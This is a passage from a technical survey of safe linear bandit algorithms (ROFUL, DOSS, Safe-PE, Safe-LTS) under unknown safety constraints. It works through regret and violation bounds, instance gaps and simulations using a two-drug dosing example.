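The patient loses 0.75 units of benefit, of which 0.33 comes from the wrong direction and 0.42 from stopping early. Scaling towards the origin is somewhat wasteful here because it also halves the first drug, which doesn't cause the side effect. With the widened reward bonus, an agent would choose (1, 0.292) from the same pessimistic set, for a benefit of 1.58. With discs of radius 0.02, ROFUL aims at (1, 0.523) and gives (0.917, 0.479), for a benefit of 1.88.

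### The regret bound

ROFUL can't get stuck the way plain optimism does. On the confidence event, x* is always in the optimistic set, so the aim's index is at least the optimal benefit. It remains to show that the clinic doesn't have to scale back too far.

The aim passes the optimistic test, so its estimated side effect is at most α + r_t ℓ_t(x̃_t), the same bound that held for x* in the proof for the widened bonus. The same scaling step therefore shows that γ_t is at least α/(α + ρ_t(x̃_t)), where ρ_t is the noise scale. Rearranging gives

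1 − γ_t ≤ ρ_t(x_t)/α.

The loss has two parts:

⟨θ, x* − x_t⟩ = ⟨θ, x* − x̃_t⟩ + (1 − γ_t)⟨θ, x̃_t⟩.

The first part is at most ρ_t(x̃_t), by the usual optimism argument. This equals ρ_t(x_t)/γ_t, which is at most ρ_t(x_t)/α because the length rule in step 4 keeps γ_t at or above α. Here actions have length at most 1, and we can assume α ≤ 1, since otherwise the limit never matters. The second part is also at most ρ_t(x_t)/α, since no benefit exceeds 1. Each patient therefore loses at most 2ρ_t(x_t)/α, and the elliptical potential lemma gives total regret of order d√T/α, up to logarithmic factors. On the same event, S_T = 0. Hutchinson and colleagues note that the result also holds when the limit and the permitted actions change from round to round, as they might between patients.

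The corresponding factor for the widened bonus is at most 1 + 1/α. When α = 0.1, this limit is 11, compared with 20 for ROFUL, so the reason to prefer ROFUL is not its worst-case bound.

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Exploiting Problem Geometry in Safe Linear Bandits*, an earlier version of the same work, show that ROFUL is itself a widened-bonus rule whose multiplier depends on the action. Let x be the longest certified dose in some direction and sx the longest dose in the optimistic set. The index of sx is the same as the index of x with its bonus multiplied by

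k_t(x) = s + (s − 1)⟨θ̂_{t−1}, x⟩ / (r_t ℓ_t(x)).

If a known cap stops the dose in both sets, then s = 1 and the bonus isn't widened. If the unknown limit stops the dose, s − 1 shrinks at the same rate as the uncertainty about that limit, and the multiplier tends to 1 + 2⟨θ, x⟩/α. The proof for the widened bonus uses the same multiplier, but ROFUL gets it from the data and doesn't need an upper bound on the benefit in advance. The 2023 version is therefore wrong to state that the multiplier tends to 1 in general as the uncertainty falls.

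A variant, C-ROFUL, uses whichever is smaller, this multiplier or the fixed one. It has the same regret guarantee as the widened bonus.

### How often the direction is wrong

For a known polytope, a gap between corners allowed log² T regret. In this section, Δ is the analogous gap between directions, defined as the smallest loss of benefit among safe actions that don't point in the direction of x*.

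To bound the number of wrong directions, compare each patient's dose with v_t, the longest truly safe action in the same direction. If the direction is right, v_t = x*. If it is wrong, v_t loses at least Δ. An argument like the one above shows that v_t loses at most 2ρ_t(x_t)/α, so every round with a wrong direction has 2ρ_t(x_t)/(αΔ) ≥ 1. Squaring and summing gives

number of wrong directions ≤ (4/(α²Δ²)) Σ_{t≤T} ρ_t(x_t)²,

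which is of order d² log² T/(α²Δ²).

The constant in the bound is large. With two drugs, noise of width 1, δ = 1%, α = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, the bound is 4.2 million wrong directions in the first million rounds, which is uninformative because it exceeds the number of rounds. After 100 million rounds, the bound is 6.9 million, or about 7% of the rounds.

A clinic that knows Δ can use this bound to stop searching. In PD-ROFUL, a version of the algorithm for this case, the clinic runs ROFUL until it has used one direction more often than the bound allows for all wrong directions together. That direction must be the right one. The clinic then discards its estimates and learns only how far it can go in that direction. The total regret is of order

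d²/(α²Δ) + √T/α,

up to logarithmic factors, or d²/Δ + √T for a fixed limit.

The √T term remains because the clinic must still find the end of the safe segment in the second phase. This is the one-drug problem, and the lower bound of Gangrade and colleagues applies to it even when the direction is known. The factor d disappears from this term because the only thing still unknown about the side effect is its size per unit of the mixture. Hutchinson and colleagues prove a similar result for the widened bonus, so this improvement comes from the gap and not from how ROFUL chooses actions.

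The gap condition is very restrictive. In the two-drug example, safe mixtures such as (1, 0.499) point in slightly different directions from (1, 0.5) and can lose arbitrarily little reward, so Δ = 0. The same happens in every convex feasible set with more than one dimension, because the clinic can always mix a tiny amount of another safe action into x*. Δ can be positive only if treatments can't be mixed freely, so the result can't replace the corner argument on an unknown polytope.

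### Finitely many directions

Suppose each patient can take only one of k treatments, or one of k fixed mixtures, at an adjustable dose. The permitted actions are then k line segments that meet at the origin. Safe-PE (Safe Phased Elimination) takes advantage of this shape. It works in phases of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds, and in each phase the clinic

- repeatedly gives the treatment whose certified dose has the largest ℓ_t, meaning the one it knows least about;
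- estimates benefits and side effects from that phase's readings alone;
- drops treatments whose estimated benefit is clearly too low;
- raises the doses of the remaining treatments as far as the pessimistic test allows.

A good treatment can look poor while its certified dose is still small. The elimination rule therefore accounts for how much better a treatment could do at a higher dose.

The smaller dependence on d comes from how the clinic collects data. Within a phase, its choices depend on earlier doses but not on the phase's own readings. If the noise is independent from round to round, the clinic can then use ordinary confidence intervals, and one interval per treatment covers all its doses. The radius depends on log k and hardly at all on d. For 100 unrelated treatments, a million rounds, noise of width 1 and δ = 1%, the radius is about 6.2, compared with about 31.5 for the ellipsoid.

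The regret is of order √(dT)/α², up to logarithmic factors, which improves on d√T when k is much smaller than 2^d. The extra factor 1/α arises because the readings from one phase may come from doses much smaller than those in the next. The proof also has larger constants. In the case with 100 treatments and α = 0.5, the bound for Safe-PE is about 13 times the bound for ROFUL, so the better rate would give a smaller bound only in far larger problems.

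### Simulations

Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with the widened bonus on random two-dimensional problems with 10 permitted directions and doses between 0 and 1. They drew the entries of θ and a between −1 and 1 and used noise of width 0.1. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds in the set of problems with α between 0.25 and 1, and 100,000 rounds in the set with α between 0.05 and 0.25.

ROFUL did better with the looser limits, the only case in which the researchers claim an advantage on their conference poster. ROFUL probably did better there because a loose limit leaves many directions restricted only by the known cap. In those directions, ROFUL doesn't widen the bonus, while the fixed rule still multiplies it by between 4 and 12. With tight limits, the unknown limit restricts more directions, and ROFUL also has to explore heavily. In the 2023 version's experiments, Safe-LTS, the Thompson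 sampling method, had much higher regret than ROFUL or the fixed rule.

Other experiments test the special cases, but only lightly. One compares ROFUL with Safe-PE over three trials on a problem with 10 drugs, only the first of which has any benefit or side effect. Discussing this experiment, Hutchinson and colleagues note that optimistic methods often beat elimination methods in practice despite having worse rates. They ran five trials of PD-ROFUL on a similar problem, but had to raise the limit from 0.5 to 0.9 and tighten the prior bounds so that the first phase would finish before the run ended. The comparisons with the widened bonus are all two-dimensional, so they also provide little evidence of how the methods scale with d.

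### Convex limits

Some limits apply to several side effects in combination. A clinic might require the vector of changes in blood pressure, heart rate and temperature to have at most a certain length. Hutchinson and colleagues cover such cases by requiring Ax to lie in a known convex set G, where A is an unknown matrix with n rows. They assume that G contains a ball of some radius q around the origin.

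For each action x, the plausible values of Ax lie in a box around the estimate. The action is in the optimistic set if the box touches G and in the pessimistic set if the whole box fits inside G. Suppose the aim's box touches G at a point u. If the clinic multiplies the aim by γ, this point moves to γu, and because G is convex, the ball of radius (1 − γ)q around γu lies inside G. The box also shrinks by the factor γ, so it fits inside this ball once γ is small enough.

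The regret is of order √n d√T/q. The factor √n comes from enclosing a box in a ball. For ordinary separate limits, the clinic can avoid this factor by applying the earlier scaling argument to each limit and using the smallest multiplier.

The idea has spread to related problems. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2025) uses optimism about the constraints when convex costs replace the fixed linear reward. Its algorithm achieves regret of order √T with no violations, improving on the best earlier rate for fixed constraints, T^(2/3). S-COLTS, an algorithm by Gangrade and Saligrama, keeps the scaling step but chooses the direction by random sampling.

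### Why the action set must be star-shaped

ROFUL scales its chosen action back toward the safe action, so, like the widened bonus, it requires the set of permitted actions to contain the whole segment from the safe action to every other action. Such a set is called star-shaped around the safe action. The set of k treatments with adjustable doses is star-shaped but not convex, because a patient can take half a dose of one treatment but not a mixture of two.

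In *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, for example, Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021) consider a drug trial in which a scientist knows a low safe dose of each drug but may need higher doses to see an effect. Their algorithm raises the doses gradually until it can tell which drug is best. They also treat the more realistic case in which benefit and toxicity increase with the dose but not necessarily in proportion to it. In that case too, the highest safe dose of each drug is its best dose.

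The safe point can be nonzero. If the clinic knows the side effect of an existing treatment, it can measure every action as a departure from that treatment and replace α with the treatment's safety margin M. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same shift.

With fixed-dose tablets, the set of available doses isn't star-shaped, because the clinic can't give 40% of a tablet. Roknilamouki and colleagues give another example, in which a car approaching an intersection can slow down to let another car pass or accelerate to merge ahead of it, but may cause a collision at a speed in between. Scaling back from the fast speed to the slow one would pass through those intermediate speeds.

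Two local conditions can replace the star shape. The agent must be able to make any small departure from the safe action, and it must be able to move an action close to the limit slightly back towards the safe action. The agent explores near the safe action first, so small reductions are enough when it later tries actions near the limit. These conditions allow gaps elsewhere in the action set, but they aren't always weaker than requiring a star shape. For example, a set of k separate treatments is star-shaped but doesn't allow small departures from zero in every direction.

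## What takes the place of corners when the polytope is unknown?

The log² T regret bound for a known polytope relies on optimistic play choosing from finitely many corners, but a clinic still learning the side-effect matrix A doesn't know where the corners are. Gangrade and colleagues therefore identify a corner by which limits meet there, because that list stays the same as the corner's estimated location changes. With this change, they again obtain log² T regret for DOSS, their doubly optimistic method.

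### Optimism about benefit and safety

In each round, a clinic that uses DOSS

1. updates the estimates of θ and A and their confidence sets;
2. forms the optimistic set, the doses that are safe under at least one plausible matrix;
3. gives the dose in this set with the highest optimistic index.

ROFUL starts from the same dose and scales it back until it is certainly safe. DOSS skips that step, so it doesn't need a known safe action. If there are no unknown limits, DOSS is the same as OFUL. Gangrade and colleagues credit Agrawal and Devanur with studying double optimism in 2014, for problems where the limits apply to running totals.

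DOSS can choose quite unsafe doses at first. Before the clinic has any readings, it can't rule out that the drugs have no side effects, and the largest dose has the highest index. In the example with benefit x1 + 2x2, the first patient gets (1, 1), which causes side effects at twice the acceptable level.

Over many rounds, though, both sums stay under control. On the confidence event, x* is in the optimistic set, so the usual argument for optimism shows that patient t loses at most ρ_t(x_t), the noise scale of the dose given. Safety works in a similar way. The dose x_t is in the optimistic set because some plausible matrix Ã satisfies Ãx_t ≤ α. Since plausible side effects are within ρ_t(x_t) of the true ones, the true side effects exceed their limits by at most ρ_t(x_t). Therefore

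E_T ≤ Σ_{t≤T} ρ_t(x_t) and S_T ≤ Σ_{t≤T} ρ_t(x_t),

and by the elliptical potential lemma both sums are of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

This bound holds for any convex set of permitted actions. It also lacks the factor 1 + (reward gap)/M that Gangrade and Saligrama list for all the hard-enforcement methods they compare.

### Naming a corner by its limits

To improve on √T, we need some property of DOSS's actions that takes only finitely many values, because the actions themselves can take infinitely many. Suppose both estimates in the two-drug example are exact and both confidence sets are discs. As the radius of the discs shrinks, DOSS gives the following doses.

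| Radius | Dose given | Benefit | Excess side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, 0.750) | 2.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.618) | 2.24 | 0.118 |
| 0.05 | (1, 0.557) | 2.11 | 0.057 |
| 0.02 | (1, 0.523) | 2.05 | 0.023 |
| 0 | (1, 0.500) | 2.00 | 0 |

The dose of the second drug changes from row to row, but every pair of doses in the table lies where the known limit x1 ≤ 1 meets some plausible version of the side-effect limit. With radius 0.2, for example, that version is −0.16x1 + 0.88x2 ≤ 1/2.

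A basic index set is a choice of d limits from all the known and unknown ones. An action activates the set if it is safe and all d limits hold with equality. The set is

- feasible if some action activates it, and infeasible otherwise;
- optimal if x* activates it, and suboptimal otherwise.

The two-drug example has four limits and therefore six basic index sets. The optimal one consists of the side-effect limit and x1 ≤ 1. Three others are feasible but suboptimal, and their limits meet at the remaining corners of S, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). The pair x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≤ 1 is infeasible because these limits meet at (1, 1), which is unsafe. The last pair, the side-effect limit and x2 ≥ 0, is infeasible because the lines x2 = 1/2 and x2 = 0 are parallel.

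An action noisily activates an index set in round t if it is in the optimistic set and, under some plausible matrix, it meets all d limits in the index set with equality. Known limits are the same in every plausible matrix, so the action must meet any that are in the index set exactly. An action can noisily activate several index sets at once, because different plausible matrices put the unknown limits in different places.

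### Why every DOSS action saturates d limits

The dose x_t lies in at least one of the polytopes that make up the optimistic set, and no other dose in that polytope has a higher index. The index is convex and, if the optimal benefit is positive, only corners of a polytope can maximise it. So x_t is a corner of the polytope for some plausible matrix, and d independent limits hold with equality at x_t. Therefore, x_t noisily activates at least one basic index set.

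Gangrade and colleagues call the result intuitively obvious but cumbersome to prove. Their proof examines where a confidence ellipsoid touches a line. A shorter proof uses the convexity of the index.

The argument works even if the optimistic set isn't convex, because it only compares x_t with other doses in the same polytope. It also shows that x_t is a corner of every such polytope that contains it.

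### How much error a wrong set requires

Suppose DOSS noisily activates the pair formed by the side-effect limit and x1 ≥ x2, whose true meeting point is (1/2, 1/2). The dose then has the form (x2, x2), and its side effect is within ρ_t of 1/2. (From here on, ρ_t is short for ρ_t(x_t).) Its benefit is therefore at most 3(1/2 + ρ_t). But optimism guarantees a benefit of at least 2 − ρ_t. The two statements are compatible only if

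2 − ρ_t ≤ 3/2 + 3ρ_t, which means ρ_t ≥ 1/8.

At ρ_t = 1/8, the dose would be (5/8, 5/8). Its side effect is 1/8 above the limit and its benefit is 1/8 below the optimum, so errors of 1/8 in both estimates are just enough to make it look safe and as good as x*. If the clinic knew the limits, the same corner would look as good as x* only with an error of 1/2 in the benefit estimate.

The general argument is the same. For an index set J and an error size ρ, the activation polytope contains all actions that

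- satisfy the known limits and exceed no unknown limit by more than ρ;
- satisfy every known limit in J with equality, and fall short of every unknown limit in J by at most ρ.

If x_t noisily activates J, it lies in the activation polytope of size ρ_t. Let P(ρ) be the highest benefit in the activation polytope of size ρ. Three numbers describe how P(ρ) changes as the allowed error ρ grows.

- The feasibility gap ζ is the smallest error at which the activation polytope contains any action. It is zero for a feasible set. For an infeasible set, it measures how far the limits have to move before they can meet at an acceptable action.
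- The separation γ is the optimal benefit minus P(ζ), the best benefit available when the polytope first becomes non-empty.
- The spread s is the fastest rate at which further error can raise that benefit, so P(ρ) ≤ P(ζ) + s(ρ − ζ) for every ρ ≥ ζ.

The spread is always finite, because the optimal value of a linear programme is a concave, piecewise linear function of its limits. It is large when an unknown limit crosses the other limits in J at a very small angle, because a small error in that limit then moves the point where they meet very far.

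Optimism bounds the benefit of x_t from below, and the activation polytope bounds it from above:

⟨θ, x*⟩ − ρ_t ≤ ⟨θ, x_t⟩ ≤ P(ρ_t) ≤ ⟨θ, x*⟩ − γ + s(ρ_t − ζ).

Comparing the two ends and collecting the terms in ρ_t gives

ρ_t ≥ η, where η = (γ + ζs)/(1 + s).

Gangrade and colleagues call η the efficacy gap. The activation polytope is also empty when ρ_t < ζ, so the clinic can use J only if ρ_t is at least the larger of ζ and η.

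The larger gap is positive for every suboptimal set. If the set is infeasible, ζ is positive. If it is feasible, ζ is zero and every action that activates it is worse than x*, so γ and η are positive. Chen and colleagues note that η is the larger gap exactly when γ exceeds ζ.

The instance gap Γ is the smallest of these larger gaps over all suboptimal index sets. (The formula printed in 2024 omits the word "suboptimal", but the earlier version includes it. Without it, Γ would always be zero, because both gaps of an optimal set are zero.)

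### The five wrong sets in the two-drug example

Here the side-effect limit is x2 ≤ 1/2, and the optimal benefit is 2.

| Limits in the set | Where they meet | ζ | γ | s | η | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| side effect, x1 ≥ x2 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| side effect, x2 ≥ 0 | nowhere | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 ≥ x2, x1 ≤ 1 | (1, 1) | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| x1 ≥ x2, x2 ≥ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
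| x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≥ 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

So Γ = 1/8.

The corners (0, 0) and (1, 0) depend only on known limits, so the clinic knows exactly where they are. Error in A can't improve them, their spread is zero, and η is only the missing benefit, as it would be for a known polytope.

The dose (1, 1) has a benefit of 3, which is more than the optimum, so its separation is negative and only its side effect rules it out. Once the clinic's error is below 1/2, no plausible matrix makes this dose safe.

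The first drug causes no side effect, so the side-effect limit is parallel to the line x2 = 0. The two can meet at a permitted dose only if the clinic thinks that each unit of the drug adds at least 1/2 to the side effect, which is an error of at least 1/2. The dose where they meet has a benefit of at most 1, so the clinic would choose it over x* only if its error were at least 1.

The remaining pair determines Γ. It has the smallest positive separation, 1/2, and is the only wrong pair for which uncertainty about the limit can increase the benefit. Loosening the side-effect limit by one unit lets both doses rise by one unit, which adds 3 to the benefit. The efficacy gap is therefore a quarter of the separation.

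### How often the clinic uses a wrong set

Call a round wrong if x_t noisily activates any suboptimal index set. In a wrong round, ρ_t/Γ is at least 1, and so is its square. Summing over rounds gives

number of wrong rounds ≤ (1/Γ²) Σ_{t≤T} ρ_t²,

which is of order d² log² T/Γ². This is the same trick that worked for corners of a known polytope.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of index sets. With 20 drugs and 40 limits there are about 138 billion, so trying them one by one would be impractical. However, Γ is the minimum over all the suboptimal ones, and with so many it could easily be very small.

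The bound's constants are large even in the small example. Rescaling the example to lengths of at most 1, as the confidence bounds require, lowers Γ from 0.125 to about 0.068. (Γ depends on the units because ρ_t bounds the errors in benefit and in side effects by the same number.) With noise of width 1 and δ = 1%, the bound allows 2.3 million wrong rounds in the first million, so it is uninformative. After 100 million rounds, it allows about 3.8 million, or just under 4%. The actual number of wrong rounds is probably much lower.

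Identifying the right limits takes much less precision than locating them. In the original units, the clinic always uses the right pair once ρ_t is below 1/8. At that point, a dose could still exceed the side-effect limit by almost a quarter. Reducing this excess to 1% of the limit takes roughly 625 times as much data.

Knowing which limits bind can be useful in itself. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that can't model exactly what annoys its customers but can tell that annoyance limits how aggressively it can test new ideas. Similarly, a clinic could learn that liver toxicity prevents higher doses and start looking for a drug that relieves it before finding the best mixture. Chen and colleagues leave open how many readings a learner would need just to identify the binding limits.

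### Why the right set gives enough benefit

Counting wrong rounds isn't enough to bound the regret, because in the other rounds, which are nearly all of them, the clinic uses the right limits but has their locations wrong. If half of those errors reduced the benefit, E_T would still grow like √T. DOSS avoids this because, as Gangrade and colleagues prove, a dose that noisily activates only optimal index sets has at least the optimal benefit.

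In the usual case, where exactly d limits are active at x*, we can prove this in two steps.

The first step shows that x_t is on or beyond d of the true limits. Take a plausible matrix under which x_t is safe. For each unknown limit that x_t is strictly inside, replace the corresponding row of the matrix with the true row. The new matrix is still plausible, and x_t is still safe under it. The action x_t must also be a corner of the new polytope, so d independent limits of that polytope hold with equality at x_t. None of them can be a replaced limit, since x_t is strictly inside those. So x_t noisily activates an index set J, and it is on or beyond the true limit for every index in J.

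The second step turns excess into benefit. If x_t noisily activates only optimal sets, J must consist of the d limits that are active at x*. Because x* is optimal, θ is a combination of the rows a_i of these limits with weights μ_i that are never negative. (A negative weight would mean that the clinic could do better by moving away from that limit into S.) Each weight is the extra benefit from loosening its limit by one unit. It follows that

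⟨θ, x_t⟩ − ⟨θ, x*⟩ = Σ_{i in J} μ_i (⟨a_i, x_t⟩ − α_i) ≥ 0,

where α_i also stands for the level of a known limit.

In the two-drug example, θ = (1, 2), so the constraint x1 ≤ 1 has weight 1 and the side-effect limit has weight 2. A dose that noisily activates this pair has x1 = 1 exactly, and its benefit is 2 plus twice the amount by which its side effect exceeds the limit. At (1, 0.557), for instance, the benefit is 0.114 above the optimum and the side effect is 0.057 above the limit.

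DOSS gets its low regret by staying slightly outside the safe set. If J contains an unknown limit, the clinic will exceed that limit in almost every round, because hitting it exactly would be a coincidence. J must contain one whenever an unknown limit affects the best dose. The excess shrinks as the estimates improve, but many patients get slightly more than the acceptable level of side effect, so a clinic that has promised each patient to respect the limit can't use DOSS.

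### The main theorem

The regret bound now follows. In a wrong round, the loss is at most ρ_t, and ρ_t ≥ Γ, so the loss is at most ρ_t²/Γ. In every other round, the loss is zero. With probability at least 1 − δ,

- E_T ≤ (1/Γ) Σρ_t², which is of order d² log² T/Γ;
- S_T ≤ Σρ_t, which is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors.

Both bounds depend on the number U of unknown limits only through terms in log(U/δ). The clinic does not need to know Γ, which appears only in the analysis.

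For the rescaled two-drug example, the bounds on E_T with and without the gap are roughly as follows.

| Rounds T | Bound without the gap | Bound with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 102,000 | 155,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,310,000 | 255,000 |

The gap starts to help after about 2.6 million patients, compared with about 205,000 when the noise is the same but the polytope is known. Uncertainty about the limit therefore makes the faster rate much less useful in practice.

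The violation bound still grows like √T because of the precision barrier, which no method with regret this small can avoid on every problem.

### When too many limits meet at the optimum

Gangrade and colleagues prove the lemma and the main theorem under a nondegeneracy assumption. Any d of the limits active at x* must be linearly independent, and the noise must not concentrate in a subspace of fewer than d dimensions. The clinic can ensure the second condition by adding a tiny amount of continuous noise to its readings.

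The independence condition fails, for example, when a clinic with two drugs monitors the same toxicity with two proportional tests and both limits pass through the optimum. In ordinary linear programming, one would delete the duplicate constraint before solving, but the clinic can't because it doesn't know the coefficients. Gangrade and colleagues think exact dependence is unlikely when the limits represent different safety scores, which seems reasonable.

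The assumption is meant to allow more than d limits to meet at x*, but then some of the weights μ_i can be negative and the lemma can fail. Suppose both doses must lie between 0 and 1, the benefit is 0.3x1 + 1.2x2, and the unknown limit is x2 − x1 ≤ 0, so a dose of the second drug is safe only with at least as large a dose of the first. The optimum is (1, 1), with benefit 1.5. Three limits meet there, and any two of them are independent, so the assumption holds.

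Now suppose the clinic has given nearly everyone equal mixtures. Let both estimates be exact, and let the plausible vectors extend 0.05 from the estimate in the direction (1, 1) and 1.27 in the direction (1, −1). The highest index in the optimistic set is about 1.60, at the dose (0.85, 1), compared with 1.57 at (1, 1). The dose (0.85, 1) noisily activates only the unknown limit and x2 ≤ 1, which form an optimal index set. Yet this dose exceeds the limit by about 0.15, and its benefit, about 1.455, is below the optimum.

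This breaks the lemma, but the regret bound may still hold. Unequal doses such as (0.85, 1) provide the data the clinic lacks, so it may return to (1, 1) after giving only a few of them. The published proof doesn't cover such rounds, though, and the theorem is proven only when exactly d limits are active at x*.

Gangrade and colleagues suspect that the result holds without the assumption, even though their proof uses it. They reason that once optimistic play leaves the safe set, many nearby doses have more than the optimal benefit, so it is hard for a poor dose to have the highest index. The example shows that a poor dose can still have the highest index in individual rounds, but they may well be right about the total over all rounds.

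### Must regret grow as the gap shrinks?

Gangrade and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on Γ, for any method that keeps the larger of E_T and S_T at most of order T^p on every problem, for some fixed p < 1. For any Γ up to 1/16, there is a problem with a gap of order Γ on which the larger of the expected values of E_T and S_T is at least of order (log T)/Γ.

The hard problem has two drugs whose doses add up to at most 1. For a small number b, the coefficients are as follows.

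| Drug | Benefit per unit | Side effect per unit |
|---|---|---|
| first | b | b/2 |
| second | 2b | 4b |

The limit on the side effect is b/2, so the best choice is a full dose of the first drug. The instance gap is also b/2. The clinic must rule out both the second drug and giving no treatment. All the differences are proportional to b, so ruling these out with enough confidence takes on the order of (log T)/b² trials. Each trial adds order b to E_T or S_T, so the total is of order (log T)/b.

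The paper presents this as proof that the factor 1/Γ is necessary, which is true for the larger of the two sums. But on problems where DOSS has S_T of order √T, the violations alone eventually exceed log T/Γ, so the theorem doesn't rule out a smaller E_T. The lower bound also has one fewer factor of log T than the upper bound, and no factor of d². The hard problem is two-dimensional and has three limits meeting at its optimum, so it belongs to the class for which the lemma is in doubt.

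## How much is gained by tolerating small violations?

DOSS soon identifies the right limits, but its violations still add up to order √T because it keeps narrowly missing the exact corner. Gangrade and colleagues analyze three cases in which the clinic doesn't need the exact corner: the clinic ignores excesses below some tolerance, the side-effect coefficients lie on a known finite grid, or the clinic chooses from a finite list of doses. They prove that in each case the regret and the violations that count are both of order log² T.

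### A tolerance on the limit

Pick a tolerance ε and let S_T^ε be the sum of only those excesses that are larger than ε. The excess in round t is at most the noise scale ρ_t, so ρ_t/ε is above 1 in every round that counts. Multiplying by this ratio gives

S_T^ε ≤ (1/ε) Σ_{t≤T} ρ_t²,

which is of order d² log² T/ε. Similarly, the number of patients whose excess is above ε is at most (1/ε²) Σρ_t². The clinic only has to know the side effects of the doses it gives to within ε, and the number of rounds in which it knows less than that grows only like log² T.

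ε appears only in the analysis and isn't an input to DOSS, so on the confidence event the bound holds for every ε at once. Two doctors who disagree about how large an excess must be to matter can both apply the bound to the same run.

The ordinary √T bound follows from this one, as Chen and colleagues show in the earlier version of the paper. The excesses that S_T^ε leaves out are at most ε each, so

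S_T ≤ S_T^ε + εT ≤ (1/ε) Σρ_t² + εT.

The right-hand side is smallest when ε = √(Σρ_t²/T), which is 1/√T up to a factor of order d log T. It then equals 2√(T Σρ_t²), twice the bound that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives directly. A tolerance near 1/√T therefore gains nothing. With ε = T^(−c), the tolerance bound grows like T^c up to logarithms, so it beats √T only if c is below 1/2. (The published paper has this condition the wrong way round.)

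For realistic numbers of patients, the new bound is better than the old one only if the tolerance ε is fairly large. In the two-drug example, with noise of width 1 and δ = 1%, ε has to be more than about 29% of the side-effect limit after a million patients. After 100 million patients, 3.7% is enough.

### Grids and finite lists

In the second case, the clinic knows a finite set that contains the true matrix A. Gangrade and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where a constraint's coefficients may be 0 or 1 because they indicate whether a compound binds to certain receptors. They modify DOSS to consider only the plausible matrices in this finite set.

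Suppose the clinic in the two-drug example knows that the first drug doesn't cause the side effect and that the second drug's coefficient is a multiple of 0.1. As before, the nearest wrong values, 0.9 and 1.1, lead to an excess of 0.056 or a loss of 0.09. The only candidate closer to the corner is the corner itself.

In general, a finite set of matrices allows only finitely many locations for the right corner. Each wrong location has a loss or an excess of at least some π > 0, so the clinic can choose it only when ρ_t ≥ π. The usual argument then bounds both E_T and S_T by order d² log² T/min(Γ, π), where Γ is the instance gap. But π can be very small, because it is a minimum over all candidates. Gangrade and colleagues call this step crude and expect that a finer analysis could improve it.

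This result is consistent with the √T lower bound. The mild and harsh drugs in the proof of that bound also form a finite set, but the distance between them shrinks like 1/√T, and π shrinks with it.

In the third and simplest case, the clinic chooses from a finite list of known doses and only has to find out which are safe and good. For each wrong dose on the list, take the larger of its loss and its excess, and let Δ be the smallest of these values. DOSS can choose a wrong dose only when ρ_t ≥ Δ, so both sums are of order d² log² T/Δ.

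The benchmark changes too, because x* is now the best safe dose on the list. If tablets come in steps of 0.2, the best safe choice in the two-drug example is (1, 0.4), and Δ is 0.1. Each patient gets 0.2 units less benefit than at (1, 0.5), but E_T no longer includes that loss. Smaller steps generally reduce the loss, but they also bring wrong doses closer to the best one.

A finite set of treatments doesn't help if the learner has to find the right mixture of them. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) proves a lower bound of order √T on regret plus violation for a problem of this kind. The difficulty is the same as in locating a corner, because weights based on overly pessimistic estimates cause regret and weights based on overly optimistic ones break the constraint.

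### A simulation with two drugs

Gangrade and colleagues tested an approximate version of DOSS on the two-drug example, with benefit x1 + 2x2 and the unknown limit x2 ≤ 1/2. They compared it with Safe-LTS, the Thompson sampling method that chooses only actions in the pessimistic set, and gave Safe-LTS the safe starting action (0, 0). They ran each method 30 times for 10,000 rounds each, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1.

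| After 10,000 rounds | DOSS | Safe-LTS |
|---|---|---|
| Regret E_T | near 0 in most runs, about 100 in rare ones | above 7,000 on average |
| Violation S_T | about 800 | essentially 0 |
| Signed sum of side effect minus limit | about +800 | about −3,000 |

Most runs of DOSS used a wrong pair of limits fewer than 100 times, or in under 1% of rounds. Violations larger than a tolerance of 0.05 had almost stopped by round 5,000. The violations were far below the theoretical bound.

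The paper describes the violations of DOSS as nearly four times smaller than the regret of Safe-LTS, but by the figures above they are about nine times smaller. The ratio of four fits the 3,000 in the last row, which is the side-effect allowance that Safe-LTS left unused. The main text mislabels this number as a loss of efficacy.

We can also work out the average doses from the totals. Safe-LTS was 0.3 below the limit on average, so its average dose of the second drug was about 0.2. Its average benefit was about 1.3, so its average dose of the first drug was about 0.9. It therefore gave nearly the right amount of the first drug, which is harmless, and much too little of the second. Gangrade and colleagues infer that Safe-LTS was still at least 0.25 below the limit at the end of the run, but a running total can't show that, since much of the slack may have come from the early rounds.

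For DOSS, a total excess of 800 over 10,000 patients averages 0.08 per patient, or 16% of the limit. The excess was larger for early patients. If it shrank like 1/√t and was capped at 0.5, the largest value possible here, a total of 800 would mean roughly the following.

| Patient | Excess side effect | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 70 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 8% |

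The first tenth of the patients would bear about 29% of the total violation.

One small example, chosen and run by DOSS's developers, can show that the method behaves as the theory predicts and that the bounds are loose, but not that soft methods generally beat hard ones. For instance, the result depends heavily on the starting action. If the clinic already had a safe treatment at (1, 0.45), giving every patient that dose would result in a regret of 1,000 with no violations and no learning. Safe-LTS is also not the strongest hard method, since both ROFUL and LC-LUCB had lower regret in other simulations.

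Taken at face value, the figures imply that Safe-LTS lost about nine units of benefit for each unit of excess it avoided. A clinic should prefer DOSS here if it thinks one unit of excess does less harm than nine units of benefit do good, and has no concern about who is harmed.

### Are small excesses acceptable?

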